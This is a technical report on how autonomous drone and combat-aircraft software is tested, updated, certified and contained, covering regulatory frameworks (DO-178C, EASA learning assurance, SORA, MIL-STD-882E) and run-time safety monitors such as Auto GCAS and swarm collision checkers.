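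The number of failures a search finds does not measure how safe the software is. One search might find 300 failures that all come from one fault, which appears only in winds the jets would never fly in. A search of other software might find a single failure that would happen on one mission in ten. The software with 300 failures would be the safer of the two. A short list may mean that the software is good or that the search was weak. The list is useful for identifying faults to repair and scenarios to run again after every change.

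### Updating the software overnight

Those repeated runs matter because Shield AI eventually expects to make updates overnight between flights, according to UA.News. In a March statement, Shield AI (2026) said that an upgrade built on a standard architecture "can happen in weeks", so overnight updates remain a goal, and a demanding one. Chur and colleagues note that automated systems for testing and releasing each change are still uncommon in robotics.

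There are good reasons to update the software quickly. An opponent that changes its jamming on Monday may defeat software that nobody can change before the end of the month. Leaving a known fault in place while engineers run more tests is also risky. Whether it is riskier to release a change quickly or test it longer depends on the change.

Some changes adjust only a setting, such as the distance between jets, while others rewrite a rule or retrain a neural network. Alysha Singh, an engineering manager at Shield AI, said that highly adjustable settings had let her team tune Hivemind quickly during the MQ-20 tests, according to Defence Blog. A wrong setting can still be dangerous, as the centre point in Orlando showed, but engineers can test a range of settings in advance and allow overnight changes within that range.

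Evidence from the old version counts for the new one only if the change affects nothing outside the part the engineers modified. For example, a new route planner that uses more of the computer's time could delay the flight autonomy, even though the flight autonomy's code is the same. The aircraft, the other settings and the tools that build the software also have to be the same as before, or the engineers have to show that the differences don't matter.

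The unchanged parts must also operate under the same conditions as before. Suppose an update sends the reserve out earlier, so that it often arrives while the patrolling jet is still there. The unchanged collision-avoidance software still fails once in 1,000 encounters. But if encounters rise from one in 100 missions to one in two, collisions rise from one in 100,000 missions to one in 2,000.

Retraining a neural network weakens earlier test evidence more than other changes do. Retraining can change every number in the network, so a network that learns to recognise a new aircraft may start to miss others it used to recognise. Engineers can't confine the change to one part of the code, so they have to retest the whole network.

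*Regression testing* means running old tests on a new version of the software. Suppose the engineers keep 10,000 scenarios of 20 minutes each. If the software must run at normal speed, finishing them in ten hours takes about 330 computers, which a large company can afford. A pass shows that the new version still handles those scenarios in the simulator, and that earlier repairs still work there. The tests can't reveal a new fault in a situation that no stored scenario covers. Engineers who adjust the software every night until it passes may also unintentionally fit it to the stored scenarios.

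Adding new scenarios each night, chosen at random from the operational profile, helps with both problems. If 10,000 of these scenarios ran without a failure, the 3/T rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 missions, though only for simulated missions.

Flight evidence is much harder to collect at this pace. If four aircraft fly three hours each before the next update, each version gets 12 flight hours. Unless hours flown on earlier versions count, the upper limit on the failure rate cannot fall below 0.25 failures per hour, however many years the fleet flies. Justifying an overnight update therefore depends almost entirely on showing that evidence from earlier versions applies to the new one.

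The record of past updates could supply some of that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after ten successes in a row, the chance of another is 11 in 12. By the same reasoning, after 100 good updates in a row, the chance that the next one is good would be 101 in 102. A crew that updates every night would then expect a bad update about every three months. A "good" update would only be one after which nobody noticed a new fault during one day of flying.

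### Who checks the developers

A developer tests software partly to find faults and partly to show customers that it works, so someone else should also judge the results. In the American armed forces, contractors and the government share *developmental testing*. The government then carries out *operational testing*, trying the system in realistic conditions before full-rate production. The services normally use early production aircraft for operational testing, so the June 2026 orders for CCA do not mean that the Air Force has skipped it.

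The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). It looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, giving testers digital twins, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these, but those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

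GAO mainly examined how testing could help weapons arrive sooner, so its findings are not evidence that any weapon is unsafe. It argues that programmes often start with unrealistic plans and that tests, which are commonly blamed for delays, merely reveal the problem, usually late. Earlier testing would reveal it while it is still cheap to fix.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. It has entries for two uncrewed Navy aircraft, the MQ-25 tanker and the MQ-4C Triton patrol aircraft, but none for the CCA. Its general findings suggest that one would be useful. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track purchasing route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology. Few programmes reported testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational setting, which is roughly where the five jets' new behaviour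 began.

By law, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, must approve the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. A second memorandum, in November, called for less oversight of testing across the department. GAO had sent its draft report to the Pentagon by then and did not assess the effects.

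These orders show that the office has lost capacity, but not how many test plans it can still examine thoroughly. Its legal duties remain, and its work is likely to grow because involving testers early takes more of their time on each programme, and software that changes every night would give them a new version to evaluate each day. With fewer staff, the office would have to examine fewer programmes closely or rely more on the developers' own results.

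## Certifying autonomous flight software

*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its software meets set safety requirements. The authority examines test results, the design, the developer's records and the limits within which the aircraft may fly. Its finding covers the design, so the manufacturer does not have to prove the design again for every copy it builds.

Permission for one operation covers much less than certification. An authority might let a company fly a certain drone along a river, below 100 metres and away from houses, without finding that the drone is safe anywhere else. American drone shows fly with this kind of permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the operator's procedures and waives its rule of one small drone per pilot, but it does not certify the software.

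In military airworthiness approval, an armed service judges its own aircraft and may knowingly accept a hazard that a civil authority would require the manufacturer to remove.

### From a failure to a software level

Civil certification starts with a list of the aircraft's functions and the ways each could fail. Engineers then classify each failure by its effect. ARP4754B, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, describes how they carry the results down to individual pieces of equipment and software. Large aeroplanes have these classes and targets:

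| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | A much smaller safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

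The billion-hour figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could happen at most once per billion hours. The smallest single-engine aeroplanes have an easier target of one per million hours.

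Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware from records of broken parts. They cannot do this for software, so they assign it an *assurance level*, which determines how thoroughly the developer must check it. Meeting Level A does not show that software fails at most once per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing could show this. The main evidence that assurance levels work is the good safety record of airliners whose software was checked this way.

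Giacomossi and colleagues apply the classes to a swarm of search-and-rescue drones. They rate a collision involving several drones as catastrophic, an uncontrolled crash of one drone as hazardous, the loss of a control link as major, and a failure to find the missing person as minor. The last failure can be minor even though the person may die, because the classes measure the danger that the aircraft add. A drone that misses someone leaves that person no worse off than if no drone had come. This reasoning fails if the rescue service keeps its helicopter on the ground because the drones are searching.

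### What level A demands of one function

Thrust reversers slow an airliner after landing by redirecting the engines' thrust forwards. If one opens in flight, the pilots may lose control, so software that unlocks the reversers must meet level A. Suppose the software is required to keep the reversers locked unless the pilot has selected reverse and both main wheels are on the ground.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires the developer to break down what the software must do into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Each line of code must trace to one of these requirements, and each requirement must trace to code and to a test. The developer must remove any code that traces to no requirement or justify keeping it.

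Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests here:

| Pilot selects reverse | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Reversers should |
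|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlock |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stay locked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stay locked |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stay locked |

If the programmer typed "left wheel or right wheel" instead of "left wheel and right wheel", the software would still pass the first two tests, which are enough for level B coverage, but it would unlock the reversers with one wheel still in the air. Either of the last two tests would expose the mistake.

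DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, and people other than the item's developers must check 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives and requires no structural coverage.

This work gives little protection against a wrong requirement or a wrong severity class. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software did largely what its requirements specified. Boeing had classed unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as only major, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. That assumption doesn't hold for an aircraft with no pilot, so engineers who convert a crewed aircraft to fly without one have to reclassify many of its failures.

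### Why a neural network does not fit

A drone may carry a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images so that it can avoid them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes where such a component conflicts with the civil certification method. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a workable route to approval.

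The civil method relies on engineers being able to specify what the software must do in enough detail to code it. "Detect every aircraft within two kilometres" is a proper requirement, but nobody can describe how every aircraft looks against every sky. The developer therefore collects thousands of images labelled "aircraft" or "no aircraft", and these examples become part of the requirement. If none of them shows a white glider against snow, the requirement has a gap that may go unnoticed.

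The method also assumes that engineers can trace the code to the requirements. They can do this for the short program that carries out the network's multiplications, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. Engineers cannot identify the weights that detect gliders, or find and remove the ones that serve no purpose.

Structural coverage is meant to show what the tests have missed. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but every image passes through the whole neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. For example, a photograph of an empty sky could give full coverage without showing whether the network can detect any aircraft.

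Finally, the method relies on a few tests to represent many cases. If a written rule makes a drone turn away at 200 metres, an engineer can test it just inside and just outside that distance and infer a great deal about how it behaves at other distances. But a neural network that is right about two similar images may still be wrong about a third. Its behaviour can also change slightly when engineers move it from the powerful computers used for training to the small one on the aircraft.

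If these premises hold, the existing method can't give the same confidence in a network as in written code. An industry committee reached that conclusion in 2021 in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of gaps in existing standards. Networks could still be reliable. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Testers can also measure how often a network is wrong, and level A doesn't require this measurement for written code. However, showing fewer than one miss per million encounters would take about 3 million representative encounters without a miss.

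### Europe's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called *learning assurance* in a March 2024 concept paper. Learning assurance is planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will perform well enough on data it was not trained on.

The developer would first define the conditions the camera network must handle, such as distances, weather, light and types of aircraft. The images must cover those conditions and have accurate labels, and the developer must keep the final test images separate from the training images. The developer would then estimate how much worse the network could perform in use than in the tests, freeze the network, and show that it still performs as well after being moved to the aircraft's computer.

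Each step addresses one of the difficulties. The developer controls the examples as carefully as they would control written requirements. An investigator can trace each version of the network to its data and training run, but still cannot trace each weight to a purpose. Coverage of the operating conditions replaces coverage of the code. The weak point is the list of conditions, because a developer who never thought of snow will not collect images of it or notice that they are missing.

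EASA acknowledges that methods for meeting some of its hardest objectives do not exist yet. It will therefore initially accept learned components only at level C or below if they were trained on labelled examples, and only at level D if they find patterns in unlabelled data. ARP4754B sometimes allows two independent items to share a function at a lower level than either would need alone, but EASA has suspended this reduction inside learned components.

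The agency also sorts applications by how much authority the software has. Level 1 software assists a person who decides and acts, and Level 2 software can act while a person keeps full oversight. Level 3 software decides and acts with a person monitoring remotely or not involved. These levels are separate from severity, so advice to a pilot can be Level 1 and still safety-critical. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, which leaves out most of what a group of drones would do when its operator gives one order and the software decides how to carry it out.

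In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning matters for mission autonomy because developers often use it to train tactics, for which nobody can label the right answer in advance.

A concept paper is guidance, not law. Formal rule-making began on 10 November 2025 with a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI assistance and for teams of people and AI, and that the consultation would last three months. Unmanned Airspace adds that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian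 and Pacific regulators a list of its recent work, which included the first proposal but not the second. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the rule-making phase runs until 2027.

### America's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets principles and leaves detailed requirements for later. Under these principles, developers should use existing methods wherever they work and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" software, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" software, which keeps changing in use. The FAA will consider only learned software at first.

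According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first notable case was a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded this in an *issue paper*, a document the FAA uses to settle new questions in a single project.

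The agreement shows that the FAA's existing process can accept a neural network, but this was about as easy a case as a developer could choose. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably use that algorithm to check the network's output for any flight. They have no algorithm that could provide the same check for a network that recognises aircraft in camera images.

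Europe's rulebook and America's case-by-case approach differ less in practice than they appear to, because EASA also handles early applications individually. It turns its concept papers into special conditions for each project.

### The joint standard

Certification would cost far more if developers had to satisfy European and American regulators separately. Both accept the DO-178C standard for ordinary software. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on a counterpart for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324.

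The August 2025 draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It accepts only components that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the developer can't use the standard. The draft doesn't cover information security or human factors.

The committee had about 1,800 comments to work through after its first ballot. It hoped to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

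EASA was mainly concerned about whether the draft would be ready in time for European rule-making. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants the finished network to be measured, including its expected error, how much small changes in the input alter its output, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions.

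The FAA's objection is reasonable at levels C and D, where a test programme of realistic length can support much of the claim. Such a programme can't do this at level A, so any future route to that level will have to rely heavily on the development process or on something outside the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for level A or B.

### Certifying the network or containing it

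A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by pairing a learned component with a simple monitor that takes over before the component can cause harm. The monitor follows written rules, so DO-178C suits it. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a design of this kind. They assign level D to the software that coordinates the swarm and level B to the monitor, so the safety case depends on the smaller and simpler program. They have only described the design, and have not built it in hardware or tested it in flight.

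Containment also makes the software easier to change. Under EASA's guidance, approval does not carry over automatically when a developer changes the network's computer or development tools, and the developer has to work out which evidence to produce again. That would make overnight updates very hard. If the safety case depends only on the monitor, the developer can change the monitored software more freely, as long as the monitor can still handle whatever that software does.

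Containment works when a simple rule can detect danger and a safe action is available. For example, a monitor can calculate the distance between a learned planner's path and another aircraft, and reject the path if it passes within 200 metres. But if the camera network misses an aircraft and no other sensor detects it, the monitor has no distance to calculate. Containment is therefore better suited to software that chooses actions than to software that interprets images, which still needs either certification or a separate sensor.

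EASA allows developers to use monitoring with a conventional backup, but only to make up for some of the gaps in learning assurance and in explaining the network's behaviour. The developer must still complete the safety and security assessments. The monitor may need to be independent of the learned component, because a monitor that uses the same faulty position data would make the same mistakes.

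### Risk-based approval of drones

Most drones are not certified. European rules divide drone flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights are in the *open* category and need no individual permission. For riskier flights, in the *specific* category, the operator usually has to show that the particular operation is safe enough. The riskiest flights are in the *certified* category and need certification much like that of crewed aircraft.

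The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to score the risk to people on the ground, and separately scores the chance of meeting other aircraft. Measures such as a parachute can reduce the ground score. The two scores give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, which determines how strict the requirements for the drone, crew and procedures are, and how much proof the operator needs. A declaration may be enough for some requirements, but an outside body must check others.

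Under SORA version 2.5, with no credit for safety measures, a drone three metres across that flies at up to 35 metres per second in quiet airspace needs SAIL III over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. The same drone needs SAIL V over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, and EASA requires a certified design at that level. SORA's supporting analysis aims for roughly ten times fewer losses of control at each higher level, so the target is about a hundred times stricter over the town, where the population density limit is a hundred times higher.

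By the same analysis, SAIL IV corresponds to about one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Giacomossi and colleagues classify their search over a thinly populated area as SAIL IV but set a target of one crash per 10 million hours, which they take from the severity classes of crewed aviation. Supporting their target would take a thousand times as many failure-free hours as supporting the SAIL IV rate.

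SORA's lower levels allow drones with learned components to fly even though no one has solved the certification problem. The operator keeps the risk acceptable by controlling where the drone goes, so the software that keeps it within that area must meet the strictest requirements.

In the United States, small drones normally have to stay within sight of the pilot or an observer, and operators who want to fly farther have relied on individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), normally below 400 feet. Instead of certifying a design, the FAA would accept the manufacturer's declaration that the design meets industry standards accepted by the agency. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger or riskier operations.

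The FAA took comments on the proposal until October 2025, and a final rule could change any of its details. As proposed, software quality would depend largely on how demanding the industry standards are and how closely the FAA checks the declarations.

### How military authorities accept risk

Armed forces approve most of their own aircraft. In the United States, each service's airworthiness authority selects the criteria that apply to an aircraft from a shared military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, and judges whether the aircraft meets them. If the aircraft does not meet a criterion, the service can require a repair, restrict how the aircraft flies, or accept the risk.

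Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The combined rating determines who may accept the risk that remains after repairs and precautions. A programme manager can accept a medium risk. A serious risk requires approval from a more senior acquisition executive, and a high risk requires approval from the service's top acquisition official.

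The standard's "catastrophic" class includes a loss of $10 million or more as well as death. The loss of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft could therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody were hurt, whereas a civil authority would look mainly at the danger to people. The standard also classifies software by how much control it has. Software that can cause a catastrophe when no person or other system can intervene needs the most rigorous analysis and testing.

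This system suits decisions that civil rules do not cover. A commander may have good reason to send a drone with a known fault if the alternative is to send a pilot to face the same missiles. Colonel Helfrich's choice to accept risk in testing was one such decision. One objection is that the service that wants the aircraft also decides whether it is safe enough, while the people who live under its flight path have no say. A civil authority can also learn little from military approval unless the service shares its evidence, because the accepted risks may differ greatly between approved aircraft.

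### What the rules leave out for groups

Neither the civil severity targets nor ARP6983/ED-324 limits how often several aircraft may fail together. Suppose ten drones fly as a group and each crashes once per 10 million flight hours. If the crashes are independent, one drone will crash about once every million hours the group flies. If every crash comes from a fault they all share, all ten will crash at once about every 10 million hours. In both cases, each drone meets the target for a hazardous failure and the total number of crashes is the same, but ten drones falling together could overwhelm the measures that protect people from a single falling drone.

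An authority that wanted to control the risk of several aircraft failing together would need a safety target for the whole group and evidence of what share of failures are common to all its members. Giacomossi and colleagues had to extend a single-aircraft method so that it could trace how one drone's fault affects the others.

These rules also do not offer a general way to certify coordination between aircraft. An assurance level applies to a function on one aircraft, but dividing a search area depends on the software in every aircraft and the messages between them. It is unclear who would have to test every permitted mix of software versions, especially when different companies supply the aircraft.

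Crewed aviation has solved a narrow form of this problem. When two airliners are on a collision course, their collision-avoidance systems exchange messages so that one instructs its pilots to climb and the other to descend. Systems from different manufacturers can do this because they are built to a common standard with a small set of messages and manoeuvres, which engineers have studied in millions of simulated encounters. A similar standard could cover separation within a group of drones, but it would be much harder to write one for mission autonomy that divides tasks, replaces lost aircraft and changes its plan during flight.

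## Safety monitors that can override the autonomy

*Run-time assurance* is the usual method for containing a learned component that a developer cannot certify. A simple, trusted monitor watches the complex controller in flight and switches control to an equally simple backup before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in 1996. In 2009, Stanley Bak and colleagues moved the monitor onto separate hardware to protect it from operating system crashes on the main computer. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International set out the method for drones in F3269, its standard practice for safely bounding the flight of uncrewed aircraft with complex functions.

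### How the monitor decides

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its learned planner sends a new command ten times a second. The backup's only manoeuvre is to brake at 4 metres per second squared and hover. Braking takes 50 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes take effect adds 10 metres, and possible error in the drone's position adds 5. The backup therefore needs 65 metres to stop the drone safely.

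1. The planner proposes to fly straight on for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor predicts where that would put the drone, which is 2 metres closer to the boundary.
3. The monitor compares the remaining distance with the 65 metres. If the drone is 68 metres away, the command would leave 66, so the monitor lets it through.
4. At the next check, the command would leave only 64 metres. The monitor rejects it and the backup brakes. The drone stops about 6 metres short of the boundary, or 1 metre short if its position was wrong by the full 5 metres.
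5. The planner regains control only when it proposes a path that leads away from the boundary.

The monitor acts while the drone is still well inside the boundary because one more command could remove the guaranteed escape. If an escape exists at the start and the monitor passes only commands that leave one, an escape exists at every later check. This holds for any planner, even one that sends random commands, but it depends on the backup working and on the monitor having correct values for the drone's position, braking strength and delay.

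The escape must also stay safe for long enough. A hovering drone eventually has to land, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup needs clear airspace in which to climb or circle.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-proven example is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects a human pilot who is about to fly into the ground, for instance after passing out in a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the jet's current and projected positions. If the projected path would hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls the jet up. It waits until the last instant, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. Defence Blog reports that the pilot does not have to do anything but can override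 the system.

*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a training manoeuvre in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness and the automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the jet. By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin sells the system, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014.

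These rescues are strong evidence that a monitor can take control from a pilot and recover an aircraft in real emergencies. Calculating the share of emergencies it handles also requires the number of equipped F-16s that hit the ground anyway. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

The system also guards against only one kind of accident, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses to such accidents, so about three-quarters of the losses would still occur even with a perfect ground monitor.

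Installing such a monitor can be slow because it needs authority over the controls. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a new version of the monitor. In January 2026, Taiwan's defence minister hoped to finish installing it by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

### Checking the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly, so that it needs no monitor. Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers used a probabilistic model of encounters to work out the best manoeuvre for each situation, and standard versions store these manoeuvres in large tables, as Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) explain in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*.

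One early table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a program that checks such a network for every input in a chosen range instead of a sample. Each unit in these networks outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so the network's behaviour splits into a huge number of simple linear cases. Reluplex searches for a case that breaks a written rule, and can rule out many cases at once. It proved that the networks the team checked never advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For another rule, it found an input for which a network gave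 the wrong advice.

Such a proof is stronger than any number of test encounters, but it covers only the written rules. An encounter may still be unsafe even if the advice is acceptable at each moment. In 2022, Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters and found some that ended in collisions, although they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight. The networks were an early prototype, so this result is not evidence against ACAS Xu as operators use it today.

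Size is another obstacle. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 units, while the camera network in SwarmNxt has 26.5 million adjustable numbers.

### How much a monitor improves safety

The following formula gives the approximate rate of unsafe failures for an aircraft with a monitor:

λ(unsafe) ≈ λ(controller) × (1 − C) + λ(monitor)

Here λ(controller) is how often the controller fails dangerously per hour. *Coverage*, C, is the share of those failures that the monitor catches and the backup handles safely. λ(monitor) is the rate of the monitor's own dangerous failures.

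Take a controller that fails once in 10,000 hours and a coverage of 0.9991. The monitor misses 0.0009 of the failures:

0.0001 × 0.0009 = 0.00000009, or 9 in 100 million hours.

If the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million hours, the total is 10 in 100 million, or one per 10 million hours.

The monitor makes this rate much easier to support with evidence. By the 3/T rule, showing one failure per 10 million hours through flight alone takes 30 million hours without a failure, while showing the controller's rate of one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000. To test the monitor's coverage, engineers could inject about 3,300 representative faults and see whether it catches them all. Flight tests can't show that the monitor fails only once in 100 million hours, so the argument for that figure has to be based on the monitor's simple design.

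### A swarm design with a monitor on every drone

Giacomossi and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden designed a search-and-rescue swarm with a safety monitor that runs on its own hardware. The monitor has a private channel to the flight computers, so a flood of messages on the main network can't block its commands. It looks for faulty components instead of predicting paths. If a motor turns at the wrong speed, for example, the monitor limits the drone's speed and makes the flight software redistribute thrust among the other motors. It also marks the drone as degraded in a status message, so that neighbouring drones take over its search area while the degraded drone serves as a radio relay.

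Giacomossi and colleagues assumed the failure rates of the flight computer and the monitor, then solved for the coverage they would need. That is more honest than assuming a good coverage figure, but several parts of the calculation need correcting:

- **The target.** A coverage of exactly 0.9991 gives one crash per 10 million hours, and the rate has to be below that. The design has no margin if either assumed rate is slightly too low.

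- **The swarm software.** The controller rate in the formula is for the flight computer, not for the less trusted software that coordinates the swarm. Giacomossi and colleagues say that the monitor also reduces the danger from bad paths to below one in 10 million hours. At a coverage of 0.9991, this is true only if the swarm software sends a dangerous path less than about once in 9,000 hours. They give no rate for it. If it did so once in 1,000 hours, the missed paths would come to 9 in 10 million hours. Their own limit for a collision between drones is one in a billion, which is 900 times stricter.

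- **A second failure.** After a fault, the drone takes up to ten minutes to fly home. The chance of another failure in that time is about 17 in a million, which the paper wrongly describes as below the one-in-10-million target. The conclusion survives, because the 17 in a million applies only after a first failure. Multiplying by the rate of first failures gives about 2 per billion hours, though a damaged drone may well fail more often than a healthy one.

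- **The reaction time.** The monitor has 100 milliseconds to detect a motor fault and respond. With the paper's example figures for a 10-kilogram drone, its formula gives only 93 milliseconds before the drone tips too far to recover.

- **Independence.** If 1% of computer failures came from a shared power fault that also stopped the monitor, coverage could not exceed 0.99. The drone would then crash at least once per million hours, ten times too often.

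Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared faults and say that measuring the coverage will require a fault-injection campaign. The figure of 0.9991 is currently a requirement for a future monitor, not a measured result.

### Eight drones with monitors outdoors

Real flights with monitors on several aircraft are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment and only 1% tested more than three uncrewed aircraft outdoors.

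Their own trial used eight identical quadrotors, each with GPS, a low-power radio and a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer. Every half second, each drone calculates a box meant to contain every position and velocity it could reach in the next four seconds. It starts from its measured motion and allows for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 metres per second in velocity. The drone broadcasts the box, and the others compare it with their own. If two boxes do not overlap, those two drones should be safe from each other until the box expires. If they overlap, the receiving drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

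A box that is too large causes false alarms. The software therefore starts with a rough box and tightens it by repeatedly halving the step length and recalculating, until its 5 milliseconds run out. In the first round of flights, this took up to 16 milliseconds because the software started another recalculation whenever any time was left. The researchers then made it estimate how long the next recalculation would take, which cut the worst case to 5.3 milliseconds.

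To test the monitors, the ground station interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. Phillips and colleagues report that the monitors detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and that braking prevented every collision.

The paper does not give the number of false alarms. The drones moved slowly on the tracking mission, which kept the boxes small. At the maximum speed of 10 metres per second, each box would be about 49 metres long and 15 metres wide, and eight boxes would have a combined area equal to three-quarters of the test site. A faster group in the same space might keep stopping.

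It is also unclear how many separate tests the 140 attempts represent. The paper also gives 140 as the number of flights by individual drones, but six flights of eight drones account for only 48 of those. Even if all 140 attempts were independent, the monitors could miss up to about 2% of collisions. The real upper limit is probably higher, because drones following the same order share the same conditions. The trial shows that the method works on cheap hardware, but it can't support a coverage of 0.9991.

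The radios were the weakest part. About 40% of the messages never arrived. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one of five messages gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Raising that chance to 99.91% would take eight messages. Sending them half a second apart, with a typical delay of half a second, would use up the whole four seconds and leave no time to brake. The slowest message in the second round of flights took 2.8 seconds.

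Phillips and colleagues derive a formula for how often the drones should broadcast, but the formula adds the message delay to the available time instead of subtracting it. For a half-second delay, it gives a limit of 1.1 seconds between messages, when the correct limit is about 0.9 seconds. Their half-second broadcast interval is short enough at that delay, but it exceeds the correct limit for the slowest messages.

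### Does the controller's reliability still matter?

If the monitor prevents accidents, it might seem not to matter how often the controller fails. This is true only if the monitor catches every failure, the backup always works, and the monitor never causes an accident of its own. Giacomossi and colleagues calculated the coverage needed to reach one unsafe failure per 10 million hours with controllers of different quality:

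| Controller fails dangerously once in | Coverage needed, above | Failures the monitor may miss, fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.99991 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.9991 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.991 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 million hours | 0.91 | 1 in 11 |

A controller that is ten times worse needs a monitor that misses a tenth as many of its failures.

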